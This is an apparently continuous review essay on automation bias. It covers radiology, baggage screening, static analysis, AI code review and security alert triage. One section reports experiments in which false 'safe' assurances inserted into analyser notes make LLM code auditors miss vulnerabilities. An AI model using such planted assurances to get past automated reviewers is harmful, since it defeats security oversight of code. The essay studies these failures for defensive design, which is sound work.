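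Kunar and colleagues tested whether telling people how accurate an aid is improves reviewer calibration. They recruited 645 people online, who each judged 200 mammograms, 12 of them with a cancer. The aid put its box on the cancer in 33%, 67% or 83% of the mammograms that had one, and only some participants were told the figure.

Knowing the figure did not reduce misses. It increased false alarms with the two less accurate aids and made people worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. People who knew the figure raised about as many false alarms as people without an aid. Those who did not know it raised fewer, although the difference was clear only for the least accurate aid. The information therefore seems to have removed a benefit of the aid without making people worse than they would have been alone.

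The choice of statistic may be the cause. Participants with the best aid learned its sensitivity, that it would highlight the cancer 83% of the time. But it also put boxes on 47 of the 188 healthy images, and only 10 of its 58 boxes marked a cancer (a precision of 17%). Anyone who took "83%" to mean that most boxes were right committed the base-rate fallacy. No group learned the aid's precision, which a reader needs to decide what to do about a box.

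A mark can also show how confident the aid is. In laboratory experiments, volunteers looked for a slightly redder patch among six patches of coloured dots. A simulated aid either put a plain ring around every patch above a threshold or graded the rings by colour according to how likely each patch was to be the target. Graded rings led to somewhat better judgements than plain ones. They still helped when targets were rare, but the advantage was weaker and was not clear against the stricter of two plain versions. Grading only the patches above the threshold also worked better than plain rings. These results are consistent with the argument that a threshold discards useful information, but the gain was small and each experiment had at most 15 participants.

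### A box around the object or an alarm about the bag

Software for baggage X-rays can draw a box around a suspicious object or raise an alarm about the whole bag, which gives a verdict but no location. Goh and colleagues (2005) and Chavaillaz and colleagues (2018) compared the two, and Müller and colleagues summarise the results. An alarm sometimes adds little, because screeners still search the image themselves. They may also overrule correct alarms when they can't find the object. A reliable box usually helps more than an alarm or no aid, but an unreliable one may not help.

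In the experiment by Goh and colleagues, marking an area with a box led people to find more of the threats inside it but miss more of those outside it. Huegli and colleagues (2020) and others found that cues help screeners most when their unaided performance is poor, either because a threat is hard to tell from harmless objects or because the screener is inexperienced. Müller and colleagues point out that wrong cues also tend to do the most harm in difficult tasks.

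Müller and colleagues tracked people's eyes during a simulated quality check in a chocolate factory to see how a misplaced box causes mistakes. Participants had up to five seconds to decide whether a tray of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. Before each tray, they saw whether a simulated AI had classified it as faulty. In half of the experiment, a box also marked the supposed fault, so the study compared a verdict alone with a verdict plus a highlight.

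In the second and better controlled of their two experiments, with 30 participants, adding the box cut errors from 24% to 13% and made people about a third faster. The average conceals a large benefit and a large cost:

| Trays with a fault | Errors with verdict only | Errors with verdict and box |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict right, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Verdict right, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
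| Verdict wrong, no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |

(In the verdict-only condition there was no box to misplace, so the first two rows describe the same situation there. The difference in the last row was not statistically significant.)

When the box was in the wrong place, participants searched the rest of the tray for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. Their eyes landed on the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. Most searched beyond the box but stopped too early.

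In these trials, the AI correctly called the tray faulty, and participants knew its verdict. But when they looked at the box and saw an intact chocolate bar, they often concluded that the whole tray was fine. They treated the box as the reason for the verdict and rejected both. A tool that gives a correct warning with a poor explanation can therefore do worse than one that gives only the warning.

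On these figures, the box reduces errors if it is in the right place on more than about 45% of the faulty trays that get one. It was in the right place on 82% of them, so it was well worth having. But two-thirds of the trays were faulty, a far higher proportion than in airport or clinic screening.

### When radiologists get the wrong category

Medical tools can also give a verdict on the whole image. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious an image is and what should happen next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

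The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%.

These drops look much larger than those caused by misplaced boxes, though the studies are hard to compare. Choosing among several neighbouring categories is more uncertain than deciding whether a chocolate bar is cracked, so a suggestion can easily change the decision. Dratsch and colleagues also compared correct suggestions with wrong ones without measuring unaided performance on the same images, and some of the errors after wrong suggestions would have happened anyway.

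### Two large screening studies

Laboratory experiments can isolate one feature of an aid, but they cannot show what happens when radiologists use it for months on real patients. Two large European studies examined such use, comparing reading with AI against the European standard of two radiologists per mammogram. Both studies combined highlights with verdicts.

| | MASAI (Sweden) | PRAIM (Germany) |
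|---|---|---|
| Before the reading | A risk score from 1 to 10 decides whether one or two radiologists read the images. They see the score. | A "normal" tag appears on the least suspicious examinations. Two radiologists read every examination. |
| During the reading | Marks appear on examinations scored 8 to 10, after a first look without them. | No marks |
| After the reading | No separate warning | If a radiologist clears a highly suspicious examination, a warning shows the suspicious area. |
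| Assignment | Random | Radiologists chose when to use the AI |

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the MASAI procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Only examinations with a score of 10, roughly the top tenth, went to two radiologists. The software withheld marks from the 70% of examinations with low scores, to avoid distracting readers and causing false alarms. Readers were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, which came close to letting the AI decide. In the first 80,000 women, the procedure reduced readings by 44%.

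The main question was whether screening with AI would miss more cancers. The final results for almost 106,000 women suggest that it did not (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Interval cancers, which are found between screenings after the last one found nothing, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit its designers had set. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the false alarm rate was the same.

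This is the strongest evidence in the field that an aid can save a great deal of human work without more misses, though a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. It doesn't show which part of the aid produced this result, because the sorting, the visible score, the marks and the instruction about the top 1% all changed together.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRAIM study, in which 119 radiologists read the mammograms of 461,818 women. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without AI, and recalled slightly fewer women.

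The warning resembles the version that worked best in Kunar's experiments, except that it appears only when the radiologist and the AI disagree. It was therefore rare. Radiologists saw it in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations, accepted it in 1,077 and eventually diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting it. About one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. That is still low precision, but radiologists accepted nearly half of these warnings, whereas those in the early study dismissed almost every mark. Holding back a mark until it contradicts the reader may be a good way to keep marks rare enough to get attention. (Some of the 204 cancers might have been found by the second radiologist anyway.)

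The "normal" tag is a pass verdict, and the published counts weakly suggest that radiologists relied on it too much. The software also computed the tag for the comparison group, but didn't show it. Radiologists in that group found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations tagged normal, or 23 per 100,000. In the AI group, they found 20 among 154,891, or 13 per 100,000. The numbers of cancers are small, and the counts are not adjusted for the fact that radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. If the difference is real, it amounts to about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the number found after warnings.

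Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with a "normal" tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning. Eisemann and colleagues could measure reading time only in the AI group, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the tag and how much from the images being easier. They calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the comparison group. Interval cancers would be a better test of the tag, but the study left those to later follow-up, according to CancerNetwork's *AI supported mammography screening leads to increased breast cancer detection rate*.

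A system that performs well in one place may also need adjusting in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI ran at 12 sites of Britain's National Health Service, without influencing care, the images differed enough from earlier ones that its threshold needed recalibrating. Until someone recalibrates the threshold, readers can't rely on what they have learned about unflagged images.

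### Planted threats

Airports measure what screeners miss with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a fictional gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The software tells the screener that the object was fictional if they report it, and reports a miss if they let the bag through. This gives supervisors a detection rate for each screener. They couldn't get that rate from real threats, because those are rare and nobody hears about most of the ones that get through.

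Kunar describes a similar study by Evans and colleagues, who slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into the ordinary work of trained readers. The readers missed the cancer 30% of the time.

Planted threats may also keep screeners alert by making threats seem more common. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets during the long period that followed, when targets were rare. Threat image projection spreads its targets out instead, but its feedback has the advantage of being mostly about threats, so it doesn't keep confirming that empty bags are empty. But in a mammogram task that Caruso and colleagues cite, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too willing to report a cancer.

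The detection rate covers only the kinds of threat in the picture library, and a screener who learns to recognise the inserted pictures will get a score that overstates their ability to detect real threats. An organisation that uses a highlighting aid also has to decide whether the aid should mark the planted items. If it marks all of them, the test measures only whether people respond to marks. Some have to be left unmarked to test whether people still search where there is no mark. The same applies when the planted item is a dangerous command in a coding agent's list of requests.

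## Static analysis: comments on code and checks that block it

Static analysis uses a program to look for faults in source code without running it. In 2014, an error known as "goto fail" made a widely used piece of security software accept invalid certificates, which are meant to prove a website's identity. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018), a simple rule about braces in one of Google's tools would have caught the error.

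A static analysis tool can report a finding as a comment on a line of code, which the developer can ignore, or it can stop the build, the step that turns source code into a working program, until someone changes the code. Even a comment usually describes what is wrong, so it gives more information than a plain highlight. The main difference is whether the developer or the tool makes the final decision. Static analysis is therefore useful for comparing advisory and binding verdicts, and large companies have years of records on how developers respond to both.

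### How Google got developers to act on findings

Google started in 2006 with FindBugs, a tool for Java code. It ran every night over the whole codebase and listed its findings on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. The team then sorted the findings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. During one week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%, because many of the real faults were not important enough to fix.

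In Google's third attempt, FindBugs posted comments during code review, when a colleague examines a proposed change before it enters the codebase. Developers lost confidence in the tool because too many comments were useless to them. Developers could also filter the comments, so colleagues saw different lists. Google ended the attempt in 2011.

Google now judges a tool by how developers respond to it. Sadowski and colleagues define an "effective false positive" as any finding on which the developer takes no positive action. If a tool reports a fault that isn't there, but the developer rewrites the line anyway to make it clearer, the finding is not an effective false positive. A report of a real fault is one if the developer doesn't understand the message and does nothing. One check at Google was always right, but developers reported it as wrong about once a week until the team reworded its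 message.

Tricorder, the system that replaced FindBugs, also comments during code review. Reviewers can click "Please fix" on a comment, and reviewers and authors can click "Not useful". The team allows up to 10% effective false positives in review comments. If an analyser's "Not useful" clicks pass that level, the team disables it until its author improves it. Sadowski chose the limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seems to have kept developers satisfied. In a later book chapter, Google puts the overall rate just below 5%.

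The actual false-positive rate could be much higher, because Google's definition counts any comment that nobody acts on as a false positive, while the buttons count only comments that somebody clicked. *Case Study on Data-driven Deployment of Program Analysis* (Ljungberg, Åkerman and colleagues, 2021) estimates that developers clicked on only about 0.8% of Tricorder's comments in 2014. However, developers can also fix a fault without clicking anything. When Ljungberg and colleagues tried a similar system at another company, one analyser's 2,273 comments received no clicks, although developers appear to have fixed 163 of the problems.

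### When a check may stop the build

Google sets stricter conditions for a check that stops the build. The message must be easy to understand and the fault easy to fix, preferably with a fix that a program can apply. The check must concern correctness, not style, and produce no effective false positives. Before enabling a check, the team fixes every existing case in the codebase so that the check doesn't break working projects.

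At Google, a check either stops the build or becomes a comment in code review. Google avoids build warnings that let the build continue, because developers ignored them.

This implies that checks should block changes only when their findings are nearly certain, and that people should be able to dismiss the rest. In 2018, Google's Tricorder analysed about 50,000 changes a day. A blocking check that wrongly stopped one in a thousand would hold up 50 good changes a day, and Google has hundreds of checks. A developer who gets a wrong comment loses only the time it takes to read and dismiss it.

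However, this rule sorts findings by certainty, not by potential harm. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that some serious faults are hard to detect reliably or to fix automatically. Google reports these in comments, which developers may ignore. That is more acceptable at a company that, like Google, can usually replace a faulty release with little effort.

The break-even formula applies to blocking too. The gain is the harm *H* that blocking a bad change prevents, the loss is the cost *C* of blocking a good one, and *p* is the share of blocked changes that are really bad. Blocking is worthwhile on average if

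*p* > *C* / (*H* + *C*).

If a correct block prevents nine times as much harm as a wrong block causes, blocking is worthwhile when more than 10% of blocks are correct. If it prevents 999 times as much, more than 0.1% is enough. An organisation that wants to prevent irreversible damage may therefore want to block on much weaker evidence than Google does, though people who are constantly blocked by mistake will look for ways around the checks.

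Facebook combines comments and blocks for security faults. Its analyser, Zoncolan, comments directly on a proposed change when it finds a type of fault that it detects very reliably. Less certain findings go to an on-call security engineer for checking. The engineer, not the tool or the author of the code, decides whether to block the change. The remaining findings go onto a list that security engineers search later.

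### The same analysis in two places

Facebook also learned how much the timing and placement of a finding matter. It first ran another analyser, Infer, every night over the whole codebase of its Android app. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 findings to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, and almost none of them acted. The fix rate, the share of findings that developers resolve, was close to zero, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the findings were false. Facebook then had Infer comment on each change when a developer submitted it for review. The fix rate rose to over 70%. (Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, put the earlier rate at around 20%, which would still leave a large difference.)

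Facebook's developers explained that a report about old code interrupts their current work and may go to someone who doesn't know that code. A comment on a new change reaches the change's author while they are still thinking about it. Ljungberg and colleagues found a similar difference within code review, where developers fixed an estimated 28.9% of the problems flagged on lines they had changed, but only 5.0% of those on other lines.

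Timing also affects which faults a tool finds. Testing and review have usually removed the worst faults from code that has been in use for a while. Developers surveyed at Google considered 74% of the issues flagged during the build to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the codebase. Part of the rise at Facebook may therefore have come from Infer reporting faults that were more important.

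Facebook's fix rate rose by about 70 percentage points even though Infer gave developers the same kind of finding throughout. A difference that large could easily hide or imitate the effect of switching from comments to blocking verdicts. At Google, blocking checks also reach developers earlier than review comments do, and they are more accurate because Google selects them for it. If they prevent more faults, the reason could be the timing, the accuracy or the blocking itself. None of these deployments isolated the effect of blocking, which would require randomly showing the same check's findings as comments to some developers and as blocks to others, at the same point in their work.

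### What a fix rate leaves out

Luo and colleagues, who studied Amazon's analyser, argue that fix rates favour findings that are easy to fix. Developers can usually remove a password from the code straight away. Replacing a weak encryption method is harder, because other programs may depend on it. A developer who can't replace the method now may still choose a better one in the next project, but the finding will count as ignored in the fix rate.

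To see whether developers learned from comments, Luo and colleagues followed them for up to a year after their first comment from one of five rules. One rule flagged files that a program opens and never closes. Of the 246 developers who received a comment from it, 142 fixed the problem during that review. Later, 62 of the 246 again wrote code that the rule applied to, and 48 of those 62 got it right without a reminder. Fix rates for all five rules settled at around 20% after a few encounters, probably because developers who agreed with a rule stopped breaking it. A falling fix rate can therefore be a sign that a tool is working. But the study had no comparison group, so some of these developers might have written correct code anyway.

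A fix rate also doesn't account for bugs that the tool never flags. If a program has 100 bugs, the tool flags ten, and developers fix nine, the fix rate is 90% but 91 bugs remain. Measuring the tool's sensitivity would require a full list of the bugs, which Luo and colleagues consider infeasible for industrial code. A team that tries to raise its fix rate has a reason to suppress doubtful findings, some of which will be real bugs.

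Facebook therefore also looks for security bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but that were found in other ways, such as through reports from outside researchers. After using Zoncolan for more than two years, it had found about 11. Like the cancers found between screenings, these are only the misses that somebody eventually noticed.

### What AI reviewers catch and what developers do with it

AI systems can now comment on much more than fixed rules cover. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automated reviewer as a response to AI systems writing more code than people can examine thoroughly. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI favoured precision over catching every bug so that developers would keep trusting the reviewer, and its own developers changed their code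 in response to 52.7% of the comments. In a talk on the system, Trębacz said a new risk was that developers would rely on it too much.

Adoption looks lower in open-source projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Between 85% and 87% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after its first comment. These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, which counts any change made in response to a comment. They also can't show whether developers rejected bad suggestions or overlooked good ones.

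The form of a comment seems to matter too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites an analysis of over 22,000 AI comments which found that comments with concrete code suggestions were more likely to lead to changes. This fits Google's requirement that a finding should tell the developer how to fix the fault, but suggestions are easier to write for some faults than for others.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built 1,000 tasks from open-source projects to measure how often AI reviewers miss bugs. Each task was based on a change that had introduced a bug which people later found and fixed. The best AI reviewer named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. It caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after the change was merged. The AI can therefore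 find many bugs that human reviewers miss, as complementarity requires.

Still, a developer who treated the absence of an AI comment as a pass would have let through more than a quarter of the known bugs. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on private company code and was also worse on large changes and on bugs that required understanding distant parts of a program. The benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has found, and it doesn't measure how many of the AI's other comments were wrong.

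Human reviewers seem to be commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes written with AI, and to 46% for other changes. Yet the share of those other changes that received a formal human review stayed at about 80%. Reviewers may be approving changes with less attention, though AI tools may also be dealing with minor problems before a person sees the code.

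### Reviewers who start from the AI's comments

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment on how an AI review affects what people find. The researchers planted faults in small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. In a third of the reviews, developers worked without help. In another third, they started from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit, delete or add to. In the rest, they started from a review that named every planted fault. The researchers had written this review but presented it as the work of an AI.

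| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines of code with comments | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

(The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.)

Developers kept, on average, 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised and mostly commented on the parts of the code it had pointed out. They reported more minor problems than developers without help, but no more of the planted faults. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of those faults on average, and developers found few of the others.

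If developers given GPT-4's list kept 89–100% of the planted faults on it, these averages imply that they found only roughly 14–22% of the planted faults it missed, while developers without help found about half of all the planted faults. The missed faults may also have been harder for people to find, but the gap is large enough to suggest that developers with the list searched less where GPT-4 had left no comment, as people did with unmarked mammograms.

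*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that starting from an AI review is counterproductive. That overstates the result, because the total number of planted faults found did not fall. Developers found more of the faults GPT-4 named and fewer of the others, and the two effects roughly balanced.

A better AI would change this balance. Yang and colleagues' best AI reviewer caught about 72% of faults. If developers behaved the same way with a review that named that share, they would report roughly 70–76% of the faults, assuming the two sets of bugs are similar, which they may not be. That would be clearly better than 50%, but the AI would also have missed most of the faults that developers still missed. This is a particular concern when a similar AI wrote the code.

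Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after people have done their own, like the delayed marks in mammography, but did not test this. They also mention an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 people were more likely to find a bug if its file came early in the review. People's attention is uneven even without an aid, so a tool could also help by directing them to files they would otherwise reach when tired.

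### When the reviewer is a language model

Many systems now give a static analyser's findings to a language model, which judges the code. The model is in the same position as a human overseer with an aid, and it can make similar mistakes. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, ran 16,572 audits with eleven model versions from four Chinese developers. The models had to decide whether functions contained a security fault, and each function came in a vulnerable version and a repaired one.

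Liu and Gao varied the analyser's notes while keeping the code the same. Some notes were true, some were false assurances, for example that the code checked a value before using it, and some were false alarms that a safety check was missing. The models could disprove the false notes by reading the code.

True notes hardly improved accuracy, but false assurances clearly lowered it. The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of vulnerable functions with true notes about the relevant operations and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. Liu and Gao later tested seven models, and four of them lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79% because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

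Accuracy alone can be misleading here, because a false alarm can't do much to a model that already flags nearly everything. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

*A* = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

*A* compares how much a model follows false assurances, measured on vulnerable functions, with how much it follows false alarms, measured on repaired ones. It is zero if the model follows both equally and positive if it follows assurances more. *A* averaged 0.16 across the seven later models (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). Neither kind of note affected one of the seven. All seven ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the result may not hold for models that reason at length.

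The models seem to have accepted assurances because they didn't check them. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. The models' acceptance of false assurances resembles the mammogram experiment, in which an explicit "Cancer Absent" message led people to miss more cancers.

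Telling the models to be careful did not reliably improve detection. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection from 64% to 82% on one set of functions, but it rose only from 38% to 45% on a new set, which could have been due to chance. Displaying the word "verify" on the screen didn't help people in Skitka's flight task either. Removing all assurances did not change detection where they had been false, and it lowered detection where the notes were true. The notes still listed the operations in question, and a model may have assumed that an operation listed without a concern was safe.

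Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. In a test on new functions, deepseek-chat compared each note with the code in one call, then audited the function in a second call with the refuted notes marked as wrong. Detection rose from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, and did not fall when the notes were true. Another model improved from 78% to 84%, which could have been chance. In earlier trials with deepseek-chat, leaving out the refuted notes helped less than showing that the code contradicted them.

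## Security operations: analysts, false alarms and automatic closing of alerts

In 2013, attackers broke into the network of the US retailer Target and installed malware to steal customers' card details. As Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) recount in *99% False Positives*, a newly bought detection tool raised an alert. Analysts in Bangalore passed it to Target's security team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that function. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most organisations avoid such automatic responses because frequent false alarms have made staff distrust the tools and a wrong response could disrupt the business.

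A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Detectors raise an alert when activity matches a known pattern or departs from normal. A central system collects the alerts, combines related ones and puts them in a queue. A first-line analyst, often a junior one, looks up the relevant logs and either closes the alert or escalates it to a more experienced colleague. Escalating an alert wrongly takes some of that colleague's time, but closing one wrongly can leave an attacker inside the network, because the team may never look at it again.

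An alert gives more information than a plain highlight because it usually names the suspected attack, but the analyst still makes the decision. Software that closes alerts automatically gives a binding pass verdict. Centres are interested in such software because they receive so many alerts. Some practitioners in a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues received over 100,000 a day. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers linked only about 0.01% of daily alerts at one large centre to real attacks.

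### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues also interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres. One lead analyst said that 99% of their centre's alerts were false positives. The interviewees used "false positive" for two things. One is a false alarm, where nothing relevant to security has happened. The other is a benign trigger, where the detector correctly finds what it was designed to detect, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, a detector may report every computer that runs an outdated version of Java, though many companies run one knowingly.

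Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers, though this relies on analysts' impressions, not a count. Some cases are hard to classify. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also the name of a database command that attackers use to delete data. Every sale set off an alert, and the analysts couldn't turn off the rule because it also catches real attacks.

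A better detector would reduce false alarms but not benign triggers, because in a benign trigger the detector has already identified the pattern correctly. Dismissing one requires knowledge of the organisation. Analysts at one centre investigated a flood of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, and the network team at the next desks didn't know about it either. A benign trigger is therefore a correct highlight that would be wrong as a verdict, and software can close it safely only if it has the same local knowledge as a well-informed analyst.

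Analysts don't always decide much either. Many centres monitor other companies' networks under contract, and interviewees said that analysts there are afraid of missing something, so they report many doubtful alerts to the customer. An analyst has reviewed each alert, but the customer has to do most of the judging.

### An experiment on false alarm rates

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) tested whether more false alarms make people worse at judging alerts. They recruited 52 people, mainly through computing courses and mailing lists at a US university, and analysed the results of 51. Each participant decided whether to escalate each of 50 "impossible travel" alerts, in which somebody appears to log in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. Some alerts had innocent explanations, such as software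 that disguises a user's location, and participants had a guide to help them spot these.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts and false alarms shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Precision of escalations (median) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Sensitivity (median) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity (mean) | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

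The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, and the difference in sensitivity was not.

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on judgement. The averages imply that participants in the 50% group escalated 78% of real alerts and about 28% of false alarms, which gives a precision of 74%. At the same rates, they would have escalated 5.5 of the other group's 7 real alerts and 12 of its 43 false alarms, for a precision of 31%. The averages for the 86% group give 33%, so the difference in base rates alone would have produced a slightly larger fall in precision than the one observed.

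These figures are approximate, because an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages. A second estimate starts from the reported median of 0.80, which corresponds to four correct escalations for each wrong one when real and false alerts are equally common. With 7 real alerts and 43 false alarms, the same judgement gives a precision of 39%; Layman and Roden observed 33%. The base rate explains about 86% of the fall on this estimate, and changed judgement explains little of it on either estimate.

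If anything, participants in the 86% group seem to have shifted towards caution, escalating a smaller share of false alarms (about 23%) and, on average, a smaller share of real alerts. People who search for rare targets in X-rays make the same shift. But each participant in this group saw only seven real alerts, too few to establish or rule out a modest drop in sensitivity.

The different mix of real and false alerts could also explain the extra time. Participants took 15.6 seconds per alert in the 50% group and 21.4 seconds in the 86% group. If a real alert took about 8 seconds in both groups and a false alarm about 24, the mix alone would account for the whole gap. Ruling out an attack may well take longer than spotting one, though a threefold difference would be large. Layman and Roden didn't compare the times for real and false alerts.

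In Layman and Roden's experiment, lowering the false alarm rate to 50% left the share of correct decisions unchanged, although they conclude that it would make analysts considerably more accurate. The lower rate would still be useful, because senior colleagues would receive fewer false escalations and first-line analysts would finish sooner.

The experiment is also weak evidence of alert fatigue. The groups reported similar workload and equal confidence. No participant worked on the main task for much more than half an hour, and everyone had to judge every alert, so nobody could start ignoring them. Also, a tired analyst would probably spend less time on each alert, not more.

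Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue by the share of alerts that nobody looks at, the false alarm rate and the decline in an analyst's accuracy over a shift. They also describe analysts coping with a constant stream of poor alerts by suppressing whole categories, skimming the queue by severity and relying too much on the tool's severity score. Most of the evidence for these habits comes from interviews and industry reports, which can't show how many attacks the habits cause analysts to miss.

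### Guiding analysts on what to examine

Analysts also miss attacks because they stop looking too soon. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, developed 13 checks with senior analysts at a commercial security operations centre in Eindhoven. The checks cover the detection rule behind the alert, other alerts from the same machines, the surrounding logs, and signs that an attack took place and succeeded. They specify what to examine but set no thresholds and recommend no decision.

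Ten junior analysts each judged 80 alerts, and five of them followed the checks. Most of the alerts came from a real network, and the researchers added others by replaying recorded attacks. A senior analyst had established the right answer for a quarter of the alerts. The guided analysts judged 92% of these correctly, and the unguided analysts 82%. The improvement came entirely from alerts that deserved escalation. Guided analysts caught 39 of 44 of them (89%), and unguided analysts caught 29 of 44 (66%).

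The checks led to ten more correct escalations but also about ten more false ones, which is still a very good trade-off. Each group wrongly escalated three of the harmless alerts that the senior analyst had checked. That sample included every alert from the replayed attacks, so the analysts' other escalations were probably nearly all false alarms too. Counting those, guided analysts wrongly escalated 28 harmless alerts and unguided analysts 18.

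The unguided analysts often dismissed an alert because of a single clue. One closed an alert about a hijacked computer because the connection contained fewer than 50 packets of data, a threshold that the centre used for a different type of attack. Two others showed the "cry wolf" effect when they dismissed a real attack partly because that type of alert had usually been false before. A guided analyst noticed the same history ("JA3 is never interesting for us") but escalated the alert because of the other evidence. This suggests that a list of specific things to verify can counter the effect, and it may work better than a general reminder like the one that failed in Skitka's flight task.

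The experiment was small, and Kersten and colleagues didn't assign analysts at random. The guided group was one intake of interns and the unguided group was the next. The guided analysts also had extra training and had to fill in a worksheet. They scored between 90% and 95%, while the unguided analysts scored between 70% and 90%, so the checks may mainly help weaker analysts. The researchers didn't measure how long the checks took.

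In a follow-up, *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues built the checks into the centre's software. They first recorded five analysts thinking aloud during 400 investigations. The analysts almost always looked at the surrounding logs, but they considered related alerts in only 48% of investigations. The new tool listed the checks, filled in simple facts and ran searches at a click. With it, four other analysts considered related alerts in 89% of 36 investigations. They also needed fewer steps to investigate real attacks, a median of 5.5 compared with 8 in the earlier study. On easy alerts, the tool sometimes kept analysts searching after they had enough information to close the case. The study did not test whether the analysts' decisions improved.

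### What analysts asked a chatbot

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts could choose what help to ask for. The largest group of queries, 31%, were about computer commands, typically what a command did. Another 22% asked for help with writing. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

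Singh and colleagues infer that analysts prefer to keep the decision for themselves, and advise designers to show evidence by default and leave out labels such as "malicious". But analysts had little reason to ask GPT-4 for a verdict, because it lacked the information to give one. It had no access to the internet or to the centre's systems, and company rules kept analysts from giving it confidential data. It could explain a command but could not find out whether the person who ran it was an administrator doing routine maintenance.

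GPT-4's explanations also often inferred the purpose of a command and pointed out suspicious behaviour, so an analyst who asked what a command did could receive something close to a verdict. The study by Singh and colleagues is good evidence that analysts want help with interpretation, but it has no data on whether they made better or faster decisions, so it can't show that withholding verdicts would make them more effective.

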